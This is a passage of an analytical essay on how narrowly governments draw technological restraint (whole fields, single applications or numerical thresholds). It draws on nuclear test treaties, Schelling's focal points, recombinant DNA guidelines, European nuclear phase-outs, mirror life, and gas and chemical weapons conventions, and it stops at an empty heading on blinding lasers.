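# Fields, applications and thresholds: how finely to aim technological restraint

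## What restraint can be aimed at

Technological restraint is a decision by one or more governments not to build, test, sell or use something, despite being able to. States have restrained poison gas, battleships, missiles and nuclear tests, and some proposals would now restrain parts of artificial intelligence. The target can be a whole field of technology, one application within the field, or whatever lies beyond a threshold, meaning a stated value on a measured scale such as explosive yield, missile range or amount of computation. The level of restraint is how finely the governments draw the target. This is separate from how much restraint they want, and it affects what they give up, how rivals get round the limit, and whether anyone can detect it when they do.

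### One technology, three cuts

Nuclear testing is a convenient example for comparing the three levels, because governments have written a treaty on it at each one.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is the widest of three treaties on nuclear testing. In the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), each party promises not to set off any nuclear explosion, whatever its size, place or purpose. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is narrower. Its first article, in the copy held by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1964), prohibits explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows underground explosions if no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's border. (An atmospheric test is an "application" only in a loose sense, since the treaty singles out a way of testing rather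 than a purpose, but it still separates tests by kind, which is what matters here.) The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, was signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1974 and let them continue testing underground up to a yield of 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as a weight of TNT.

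Each cut has its own drawback.

Restraint aimed at a broad target also blocks harmless uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, a commentary on the 1996 treaty, explains that the treaty bans any nuclear explosion in any environment, including underground, so civil explosions are banned too. Twenty years earlier, both superpowers had wanted to keep that option. They left peaceful explosions out of their 1974 treaty and covered them in a companion agreement in 1976. Under that agreement, whose text the National Academies reproduce, each side reserved the right to set off civil explosions of up to 150 kilotons each. The full ban ruled out such explosions, including for projects like digging canals.

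A narrow limit invites substitution, in which the restrained party gets what it wanted by a means the limit still allows. The 1963 treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water, but it still allowed underground tests. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a White House fact sheet from 1976, mentions that both countries had conducted many tests above 150 kilotons in the previous decade. Given the 1963 ban, these tests must have taken place underground.

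A numerical limit is attractive because somebody can check it, at least in principle. But yield, measured in kilotons, is a proxy for the things people object to, such as fallout, new and larger warheads, or the arms race. The parties limit yield because they can measure it more readily than the harm itself, and the proxy may be a rough one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017) puts the 150-kiloton limit at about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so the treaty left both sides free to test weapons that could destroy a city.

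Narrower limits on nuclear testing have not consistently entered into force faster. The 1963 treaty entered into force 66 days after it was signed, according to DocsTeach's *Test Ban Treaty*, while the 150-kiloton treaty took more than sixteen years. The full ban is still not in force after thirty years, although *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025) counted 178 ratifications. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and The Korea Times reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) that nine of them had not. Part of the delay comes from this requirement rather than the ban's breadth, and a treaty with an easier requirement might have been in force long ago.

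### Why "no gas" is easier than "some gas"

The best-known argument for simple, wide limits comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. It starts from a puzzle in which two people must make the same choice without talking to each other, so each chooses whatever he expects the other to expect. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) tried such puzzles on informal samples of respondents. Asked to name heads or tails and win a prize if they matched, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Told to meet a stranger somewhere in New York with no place arranged, a majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. In technological restraint, a focal point is a line that parties converge on without further bargaining because it is simple and conspicuous.

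Uniqueness matters as much as prominence. In one of the puzzles, two commanders each had to choose a line on a map for their troops without consulting each other, and they avoided a clash only if they chose the same line. More than half of the respondents drew the line along the river. The other fifteen drew fourteen different lines. A road might have served as well if there had been only one, but the map showed several and nothing singled one out.

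Schelling applied this to war. He treated the two sides' abstention from poison gas in the Second World War as a largely tacit agreement, and asked what other agreement they could have reached without talking. Possible alternatives included allowing gas only against soldiers, only by the defender, or only after a warning. Some of these might have been fairer or more sensible than a total ban. But unlike "no gas", "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and when, and each side would have had to guess the other's answers.

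Nuclear weapons come in a continuous range of sizes with no natural break, and Schelling concluded that limits of this kind "have to be qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous". Violations of such limits are easier to spot, but a limit also holds partly because each side doubts that the two could find another if it broke. Using gas where none had been used is a dramatic act that puts every other restraint in question, while going slightly over a numerical limit is only a little more of the same. Schelling makes a similar point about bargaining, where someone who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but someone who retreats to 49 looks likely to keep retreating.

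This counts against numerical limits less than it first seems to. Schelling was writing mainly about limits that enemies find by manoeuvre, with little or no communication, and he thought the pull of focal points was weaker, though still present, once people can talk. Negotiators can write "150 kilotons" into a treaty. His evidence was also limited. He had a few dozen respondents per puzzle, and his claim about nuclear limits rested on a thought experiment whose result he predicted but did not test. A number can also become conspicuous simply because someone has already agreed on it. Schelling noted how often bargainers settle on a figure from an earlier negotiation, and the superpowers reused 150 kilotons in 1976 for civil explosions, though they had a practical reason to, since a higher civil limit would have offered cover for a weapon test.

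The limit people can agree on is often not the one that best matches the harm, and Schelling accepted that a focal limit may bring "unnecessary" nuisance to both sides. So a wide ban may be worth having, even though it blocks harmless uses, if nobody can agree on a limit that fits the harm better.

### Rules, standards and who pays

Once the parties have a target, they must decide how much of its content to fix in advance. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and a driver learns for certain what it required only when a court rules on what he did. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice as a question of cost. With a rule, the lawmaker works out in advance what conduct is acceptable and writes it down. With a standard, each person deciding how to act has to work this out, and so does whoever judges the case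 afterwards. If the same conduct comes up thousands of times, it takes less effort to do the work once. If it comes up rarely and in varied forms, writing a detailed rule is probably wasted effort.

The 1974 treaty contains both a rule and a standard. Paragraph 1 of its first article sets a limit of 150 kilotons, and paragraph 2 obliges each party to limit the number of its underground weapon tests "to a minimum". Because the parties had agreed on a figure for yield, a test was either over the limit or not, even if its yield was hard to measure. They did not have to agree on a figure for the minimum, so nobody could show that a party had exceeded it. In a dispute between private citizens, a court would eventually supply the figure, but the treaty provided only for consultation between the two parties. Each government was therefore left to judge its own minimum and to distrust the other's.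 Standards also leave room for strategy, because the restrained party usually knows better than anyone else how much compliance would burden it and can use that knowledge to argue in its own favor.

The level of restraint is separate from the distinction between rules and standards, though the two are easily confused. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when the law gets that content. A ban on all nuclear explosions is very coarse but is still a rule. A ban on explosions "for hostile purposes" would be narrower but would work largely as a standard, because someone would have to decide afterwards what the purpose was. The common complaint that rules catch the wrong cases is therefore often a complaint about simple rules. A more detailed rule would catch fewer wrong cases, but it would take more work to draft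 and to learn.

Together with Schelling's argument, this gives total bans an advantage, because "none" is both focal and easy to apply. A numerical threshold is easy to apply once someone can measure it, but the parties have to negotiate it. A limit defined by purpose may be focal, but each case can take a lot of work to judge.

### How a proxy goes wrong

A proxy is over-inclusive when it stops things that would have done no harm, and under-inclusive when it lets harmful things through.

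Suppose there are 100 projects, 10 of them dangerous. Inspectors cannot observe directly which projects are dangerous, but they can measure a project's size on a scale from 1 to 100, and dangerous projects tend to be large. The regulator bans every project above a chosen size.

| Prohibited above size | Dangerous projects stopped | Dangerous projects missed | Harmless projects stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
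| 30 | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| 50 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| 80 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The best line depends on how bad a miss is compared with losing a harmless project. If a miss is 5 times as bad, the three lines do as much harm as losing 35, 22 and 26 harmless projects, so the middle line is best. If it is 20 times as bad, the totals are 35, 52 and 101, and the regulator should choose the first line and accept the loss of 35 harmless projects. The middle line is best only if a miss is between about 3.7 and 11.5 times as bad. Two people who agree on every figure in the table can still disagree about the threshold if they disagree about that ratio.

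The table also leaves out how people react to the limit. Suppose the regulator chooses 50, and the builders of four dangerous projects find that they can do nearly the same thing at size 49, which the rule allows. The limit now stops 4 dangerous projects and misses 6, and it still stops the 12 harmless ones. At the ratio of 5 to 1, the total loss rises from 22 to 42. A proxy that tracks the harm well when the regulator chooses it may track it badly a few years later, partly because builders respond to the choice.

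### Four tests of whether a limit has held

People mean different things when they say a limit "held". It helps to ask separately whether anyone crossed it, how long the restraint lasted, whether the limit was binding (that is, whether it forbade something an actor would otherwise have done), and whether it prevented the harm it was meant to prevent.

If the nuclear powers had signed a treaty in 1962 banning any explosion above 500 megatons, it would by now have a perfect record of compliance going back more than sixty years. The largest bomb ever set off, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of October 1961, yielded about 50 megatons. The treaty would have changed nothing, because no government was about to test a device above the limit, and the fallout and the arms race would have continued exactly as they did. Such a treaty would do as well as a limit can on the tests of crossing and duration but fail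 the other two completely.

The 150-kiloton limit seems much more likely to have constrained testing, since the 1976 fact sheet mentions many larger tests. This evidence is still indirect, because the White House was recommending the treaty and had an interest in showing that it would restrict testing. Also, what a country did in the decade before a limit is only a guide to what it would have done in the decade after without the limit.

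Even the simpler-looking tests take some care. We could count the 1974 treaty's duration from July 1974, when the leaders signed it, from 31 March 1976, when the limit was to begin, or from 11 December 1990, when the treaty entered into force. The full ban has never entered into force, yet the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke in 2026 of "decades of restraint". It makes more sense to measure how long states have kept to a limit than how long a treaty has been in force. Even a limit of zero does not end arguments about whether somebody has crossed it. The Korea Times also reported that President Trump had accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny, and that late in 2025 the United States and Russia had threatened to resume testing.

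The test of harm prevented is the hardest to apply, because someone has to say which harm. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a technical report on American testing, notes that the test treaties had both environmental and arms control reasons behind them. The parties to the 1963 treaty wanted to end the radioactive contamination of the environment, and they declared that they also sought a permanent end to all nuclear weapon tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union moved their own tests out of the open air, which served the environmental aim well. The treaty did much less to end testing, since all three governments continued underground for decades.

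## Restraint on a whole field

Anyone who closes a field has to define its boundary. The boundary can follow a technique, such as joining DNA from different species, a product, such as electricity from nuclear fission, or a physical property, such as the handedness of molecules. None of these boundaries separates harmful work from harmless work, so closing the field stops a good deal of harmless work too. It also prevents uses that people can't yet name, because researchers find many uses only by working in the field.

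The people who lose out from restraint on a whole field usually know that field best. They can point to the parts that look safe and ask for an exception, and they're often right that those parts are safe. This is the main reason field-wide restraint tends to narrow.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different sources, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. In June 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*. The virus causes cancer in hamster cells and the bacterium lives in the human gut, so Pollack feared that the combination might cause cancer in people (Pollack and Cobb 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). That summer Berg lectured on his work at a course in Sicily. About eighty people there argued over the hazards until midnight, according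 to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, and Berg put the experiment off.

In July 1974 Berg and other molecular biologists published a letter asking their colleagues to hold back too. The request was narrower than a moratorium on recombinant DNA, although later writers often call it that, as *A Controversy On Tape* does. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes two kinds of experiment that the signatories wanted researchers to defer. One was giving bacteria resistance genes of a type their species did not already have. The other was linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The signatories asked only that nobody link ordinary animal DNA to plasmids "lightly", because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses, and they did not ask researchers to hold back from other experiments.

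So the best-known example of scientists closing a field did not quite close one. The signatories did not know how the new molecules would behave, and they called for restraint only on the experiments that worried them most.

The deferral lasted until a meeting at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* reports that the participants agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They also settled on four levels of physical containment, according to *CRISPR as agent*. Most experiments could then go ahead in a laboratory with suitable containment.

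In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into guidelines for the work it paid for. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with an open bench, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks. A second scale rated the bacterium that received the DNA. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 was a strain weakened so that fewer than one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 was a strain for which animal tests had confirmed this. The more dangerous the DNA seemed, the higher the level required on one scale or both. NIH still forbade a few things, including cloning the genes for potent toxins and releasing modified organisms into the environment.

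NIH began to relax these rules at the end of 1978. It exempted whole classes of experiments and lowered the containment required for most of the others. By the early 1980s, most of the work needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice.

The record on the four tests is respectable but small. The 1974 deferral seems to have held, though for only seven months. It was binding on at least Berg's laboratory, which had planned one of the deferred experiments. It is very hard to say whether it prevented any harm. NIH relaxed its rules because the hazards came to look smaller than scientists had feared, and if they were small, the restraint prevented little. That doesn't make the deferral a mistake, since nobody knew this in 1974 and a few months' delay was a minor setback.

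### Leaving nuclear power

Several European countries have kept out of nuclear power for far longer than seven months. Their bans also come closer to covering a whole field, although even Austria's 1978 law covers only fission plants that generate electricity for the power supply, and research reactors remain legal.

| Country | What it ruled out | How long it held | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
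| Austria | Building or running nuclear power plants | 48 years so far | In force |
| Denmark | Nuclear power in the energy supply | 41 years so far | Under review in January |
| Italy | Nuclear power, after a referendum in 1987 | 39 years | Parliament voted in September to allow a return |
| Germany | All nuclear power, in stages from 2001 | 25 years so far | No reactor running; the chancellor regrets the exit |
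| Belgium | All seven reactors, in stages, and any new ones | 22 years | Parliament repealed the law in 2025 |

Austria's exit from nuclear power is the oldest and the firmest. The environment ministry's *Totschnig zu 40 Jahre Tschernobyl* (BMLUK, 2026) dates it to the 1978 referendum, in which voters narrowly stopped a finished plant at Zwentendorf from starting. The constitution now protects the ban. In April 2026 every party in parliament voted to continue the policy and rejected small modular reactors, according to 5min.at's *Österreich bekräftigt striktes „Nein“ zur Atomkraft*. When Norbert Hofer, a former leading politician of the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ), called for a looser law that December, his party dismissed the idea the same day as his private opinion (FPÖ, 2026).

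Belgium, by contrast, passed a law in January 2003 that required all seven of its reactors to close, but not immediately. The first two, Doel 1 and 2, were due to close in 2015, but parliament amended the law to give them ten more years. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) lists no closure before September 2022, so the phase-out closed no reactor permanently for more than nineteen years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government negotiated a further ten years for the two newest reactors. Parliament repealed the law in May 2025. Two old reactors still closed later that year, but by November 2026 the government was negotiating to buy all seven and planned to develop new ones.

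How long a phase-out has lasted depends on which restraint is counted. A phase-out with distant dates restrains new construction at once but does not require existing plants to close until those dates arrive. Much of the Belgian law's apparent durability came from the years in which no plant had to close.

Denmark and Italy are reconsidering their bans on nuclear power with newer, smaller reactors in mind. Denmark's parliament voted against nuclear power in 1985 but agreed in early 2025 to examine newer technologies. NDTV's *Denmark Considering Building Small Nuclear Reactors, Lifting Of 1985 Nuke Ban* describes a ministry interested in small modular reactors of up to 300 megawatts, though it wanted more information before any political decision. The Italian government has also focused on small reactors, and Italy's senate gave final approval to a law on 23 September 2026, by 81 votes to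 51. The law does not authorise any reactor, as the Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) explains, and the government has twelve months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites. In both countries, supporters of nuclear power can argue that the old ban was about a different kind of reactor. Austria's parliament seems to have anticipated this argument.

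All five countries drew roughly the same line, "no nuclear power", which is as simple as "no gas". Its breadth therefore can't explain why it lasted 48 years in Austria and 22 in Belgium. The countries differed much more in what they gave up. Austria and Denmark had no power reactor in operation to lose, and both had alternatives. Wind supplied 58 per cent of Denmark's electricity in 2024. In Austria, the SPÖ (2026), the Social Democrats, put power from hydroelectric plants whose construction costs are already paid off at 2 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 18 to 50 cents from small reactors. The party opposes nuclear power, and comparing old dams with new reactors favours the dams, but cheap hydropower makes a nuclear ban easier to live with.

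Italy had something to lose by giving up nuclear power, since it was running four reactors before the 1987 referendum. Voters rejected nuclear power again in 2011. However, the country then became one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from nuclear plants in neighbouring countries.

Germany is the main difficulty for this explanation. The government agreed a phase-out with the operators on 11 June 2001, according to Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026), and sped it up after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The last three plants closed in April 2023. This was a large sacrifice, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called it a serious strategic mistake, according to Digi24's *Friedrich Merz*, but the reactors have not reopened. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that a group of former plant managers told the government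 in June 2026 that a restart was technically feasible, while Digi24 reported that reviving fully closed plants was not considered feasible in the short term. Once a country has shut its plants, the cost of reopening them helps keep them shut, even if political support for the restraint has gone.

Five countries are too few to settle the question, and public feeling about Chernobyl and Fukushima surely mattered a lot. Still, I think cost explains much more than breadth does.

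The other two tests add little in favour of the bans. No government was likely to build a secret power station, and one that wanted out could change its own law, so the lack of violations is almost no evidence that the bans restrained anyone. On the test of harm, a national ban lowers the chance of an accident at home but not in neighbouring countries. When the Swiss parliament voted in June 2026 to lift its ban on new plants, subject to a popular vote, Austria's Greens objected that the new plants would stand close to the border (Grüne, 2026).

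### Mirror life

Mirror life would consist of organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the ones in all known life. Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and use right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse, but nobody has made one.

The geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis once proposed that mirror life could be a self-contained system that would not affect other life, as *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts. In December 2024 Church and more than 30 other scientists warned in *Science* that this separation could make it dangerous. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and key parts of the human immune system could not detect it, so it might spread widely and cause fatal infections.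 They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that these fears were misplaced.

The evidence is necessarily indirect. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* points out that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the accompanying technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that a mirror bacterium would also find fewer nutrients it could use. But some of the scientists who gave the warning had something to lose by it. Adamala and Glass explain in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had begun working towards a mirror cell in about 2018, and they now want such research to stop.

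Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists weigh the risks of mirror life* quotes Glass as saying that "pretty much everybody agrees" that mirror life would be bad. The dispute is about how far short of a mirror cell research should stop, and much of it concerns the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins from genetic instructions. A working mirror ribosome could mass-produce mirror proteins. The Centre for Future Generations' *Mirror life* explains that building one requires mirror proteins in the first place, so progress has been slow.

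The biologist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory is trying to build a mirror ribosome, wants the line drawn at a later stage of research. Zhu (2025) argues that a mirror organism is well beyond present science. His group took nearly four years to synthesise one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has worked on a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and is still years from finishing, and even then the ribosome would make only short peptides and small proteins. Mirror molecules are already useful. The body breaks them down slowly and reacts to them mildly, so dozens are in development as drugs, and a mirror ribosome would probably make it much faster to find more.

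Zhu therefore proposes a checkpoint at a different achievement, the first self-replicating cell assembled from ordinary biological parts. Nobody can build one yet. Since a mirror version would be much harder, he expects governments to have time to act afterwards and to know better what to forbid.

Others think this would be too late. The National Academies' proceedings of a 2025 workshop include the suggestion that a mirror ribosome "might be a red line", because it might open a path to self-replication in a PURE system, a mixture of purified components that makes proteins outside a cell. They also include a call for unambiguous technical milestones at which work would stop while people weighed the evidence. A RAND strategy, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises, rejects adjusting rules as knowledge grows. It warns that there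 are few reliable early signs, and that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible.

Much depends on the length of the gap after Zhu's checkpoint. He expects a long one because chemists would have to synthesise a mirror cell's parts from scratch. But a good mirror ribosome would remove some of that work, and if laboratories had already built one by the time they could assemble an ordinary cell, the gap might be much shorter. Zhu can reply that his simplified ribosome would be too weak for this, which is a fair answer about the first version but less so about later ones.

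He also compares an early ban with banning molecular cloning long before anyone had used it to make insulin. The history of recombinant DNA only partly supports him. Scientists held back some cloning experiments in 1974, but recombinant insulin still arrived a few years later because the restraint was brief and left most of the field open. The comparison is a better argument against a long, wide ban than against a pause at one step. It also leaves out the possibility that worries RAND most, that a bad result with mirror bacteria might not allow a second attempt.

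Stopping even earlier, at mirror molecules themselves, would also mean giving up the drugs. The Straits Times article favours leaving useful molecules free while limiting work "aimed at mirror life". This limit is narrower, but someone has to judge each project's aim, and the same ribosome could serve a drug company or a laboratory trying to build a mirror cell. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established mechanism for deciding which research to restrict. Restraint so far consists mostly of recommendations and funding decisions. According to *Mirror-image life*, UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror organisms, and several philanthropic funders have said they will not fund research with that goal.

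Nobody has crossed the line at making mirror cells, but the line is less than two years old and nobody can make one yet. A few researchers, such as Adamala and Glass, have given up a long-term ambition because of it. A line at mirror ribosomes would constrain Zhu's laboratory now, which is largely why it is so much harder to agree on. The consensus against mirror cells may last, but it won't be seriously tested until a laboratory can make one and has a reason to.

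## Prohibiting one application

A government that wants to stop one use of a technology and keep the rest can ban either a device or a purpose. It could ban shells that spread gas, or it could ban poisoning people in war by any means. A device ban is easier to apply because anyone can see whether an object is a shell, but an engineer can often get the same effect with a different object. A purpose ban also covers the substitutes, but someone has to work out what the owner of a chemical or a laser means to do with it.

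### From gas shells to gas

The powers that met at The Hague in 1899 restricted one type of device, agreeing not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). The declaration entered into force on 4 September 1900, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*.

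This wording left out any gas weapon that was not a projectile. Arguably it also left out a shell that released gas and burst into fragments, because spreading gas was then not its "sole object". *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism* (Vec, 2017) describes how German lawyers used this argument. After the war some went further and claimed that a gas shell's main purpose was to render the enemy harmless, so spreading gas was not its only purpose. On that reading the declaration could hardly have covered any weapon.

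Germany tried gas shells first. It fired 3,000 projectiles filled with an irritant at Neuve-Chapelle in October 1914 and 18,000 tear-gas shells at Bolimów in January 1915, but neither attack had any effect (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*). The Germans then looked for other ways to deliver gas (*Gas warfare*, 1914-1918-online). On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas towards the Allied lines. It killed or injured about 6,000 French troops.

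When accused of breaking the law, Germany replied that the declaration covered only gas delivered by projectile. A British minister, H. J. Tennant, conceded that the wording was limited in this way when a member of parliament asked him about it the following month. But he added that "obviously the diffusion of the gases was the object of the prohibition", however an army released them (Hansard, 1915).

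Better wording would probably not have prevented Ypres. The Hague rules on land warfare also banned "poison or poisoned weapons", without naming a method of delivery. German writers replied that gas was not a poison, and the French jurist Antoine Pillet also thought that this ban covered only liquids and solids. Germany had already fired gas shells, so it was not using cylinders to comply with the declaration. The British released chlorine from cylinders at Loos a few months later. Both sides then switched to gas shells, which the declaration covered much more clearly, and had fired 66 million of them by the end of the war.

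Vec notes that no surviving document explains the German decision. Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed the attack, later claimed that the chief of the general staff had personally reviewed its legality and had no doubts. The gap in the wording probably did not cause the attack, though it gave Germany an argument to use afterwards and may have eased some consciences beforehand.

After the war, governments widened the wording, though they nearly chose another narrow limit. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee decided that it was impossible to restrict the manufacture of particular gases, because several had large and growing peacetime uses. It proposed banning the use of gas only against cities and other large groups of civilians, a version of Schelling's "some gas". The American delegation objected and obtained a ban on all use of gas in war. France never ratified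 that treaty, but the Geneva Protocol adopted its language three years later. The ICRC's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925) covers "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices", along with bacteriological warfare. It dropped the limits to projectiles and to a "sole object", which had left room to defend the use of gas cylinders at Ypres.

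The Protocol was also narrow because it prohibited only use in war. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that governments remained free to develop, make and stockpile gas. They also bound themselves only towards other parties, and many declared that they would retaliate in kind, so for them the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first. All the major powers entered the Second World War with chemical weapons but hardly used them on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this mainly to the fear of retaliation and the knowledge that gas would not win the war. Japan did use gas against China, which had no gas of its own.

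A ban on manufacture was much harder to write. René Viviani, a French delegate to the League of Nations, had argued in 1920 that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, and that manufacture was even harder to prevent for gas than for guns because of what the gases were made of. Chlorine and phosgene were ordinary industrial chemicals. One way round this was to define the banned gases by their purpose. At the conference that produced the Protocol, the American senator Theodore Burton proposed to ban exports of gases "intended or designed" for use in war, as Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) records. The Protocol did not include the export ban, but governments used the idea of intent again when they banned the weapons themselves.

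### The general-purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. Each is based on a general-purpose criterion, a rule that prohibits the use of any material for hostile purposes but allows peaceful uses.

The chemical convention applies the criterion in steps. The text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) starts with toxic chemicals, which it defines as chemicals whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. These include an enormous number of substances, among them chlorine. They all count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against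 chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The types and quantities of a chemical must also fit the purpose its owner claims.

The condition about quantities makes intent easier to judge. If a waterworks needs 10 tonnes of chlorine a year and stores 10,000, an inspector knows that water treatment can't be the whole explanation, without having to establish the manager's intentions. The biological convention similarly covers germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification.

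A munition such as a shell or a tank counts as a chemical weapon if it was "specifically designed" to do harm by releasing toxic chemicals. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's authority for the convention (NACWC), notes that the definitions all depend on what the items' makers intended.

In Kaplow's terms, the criterion works largely as a standard, which would be unworkable as a basis for routine inspection of the world's chemical industry. The convention therefore also has rules, set out in three lists called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check. Schedule 1, which has the strictest controls, covers chemicals that states have made or used as weapons, or that pose a similarly high risk, and that have "little or no use" for permitted purposes, as a WTO guide to export rules puts it. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk,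 including some used in the last step of making a nerve agent, according to NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene that have been used as weapons but that industry makes in large amounts.

These lists are not the prohibition itself, though readers often mistake them for it. The OPCW states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine is in none of them, but it is a chemical weapon if a soldier releases it to kill people, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains.

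### What the list missed

The Novichok nerve agents are the best test of this arrangement. The Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War, but the schedules of the chemical convention, which entered into force in 1997, did not include them. In March 2018 somebody used one in Salisbury, England, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had worked for Britain. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that the OPCW confirmed the substance was a Novichok.

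If the convention had defined chemical weapons by its schedules, it would not have covered the substance the poisoner used. The schedules were out of date, but the general-purpose criterion still covered the substance because it was toxic and its purpose was murder.

Scheduling did matter for inspection. States don't have to routinely declare stocks of an unscheduled chemical, and the matching inspections don't cover it, so a state could keep a small amount of Novichok with less risk that inspectors would come across it. Listing the agents brought them under the strictest set of these rules, according to Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 amendment*.

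Changing the list took most of two years, even after an attack in an English city. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* reports that the OPCW's executive council backed one proposal in January 2019 but could not agree on a Russian one in February. Part of the Russian proposal concerned chemicals that some sources had described as alternative structures for Novichoks. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) records that the member states adopted two sets of additions on 27 November 2019, which took effect on 7 June 2020. Chemistry World noted that nobody had added a chemical to the schedules since 1997.

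The Chemical Weapons Convention's list of chemicals went unchanged for 23 years, while its general-purpose criterion covered any new ones that chemists developed. The treaty needed both, because a list alone would have become outdated and inspectors would not have known where to start with only the criterion.

### Breaches that the wording covered

Large breaches of both conventions are sometimes cited as evidence that such bans do not work. It helps to ask what exactly failed.

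The Soviet Union was building a new generation of biological weapons when it signed the 1972 convention, and this huge secret programme ran into the 1990s. The convention's wording clearly prohibited the programme, but verification failed because there were no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Still, the two kinds of failure are connected, because a ban worded by purpose needs better inspection than a ban on a conspicuous object. A government can count missiles, but a fermenter that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, so inspectors have to learn what goes on inside the building and why. The biological convention's wording is very hard to get round, but the convention provides almost no means of checking compliance. The chemical convention has the same kind of wording with inspectors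 behind it, and it has done better. By 2022 its members had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stockpiles, Scharre and Lamberth report, and they destroyed the rest in 2023.

Syria showed why the word "declared" matters. Bashar al-Assad's government used chemical weapons both before and after it joined the convention in 2013. Any stocks it hid from the inspectors were another failure of verification. Chlorine was different, because Syria had every right to own it for ordinary purposes and inspectors could not have removed it all. The convention's wording was adequate for chlorine attacks, and outsiders did find out about them. OPCW investigators eventually found reasonable grounds to blame the Syrian air force for the attack on Douma in April 2018. But Assad faced no penalty that he feared. Scharre and Lamberth make this point about retaliation, since most of his victims were civilians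 who had no gas masks and could not reply in kind.

Better drafting would have changed little in either case.

### Blinding lasers

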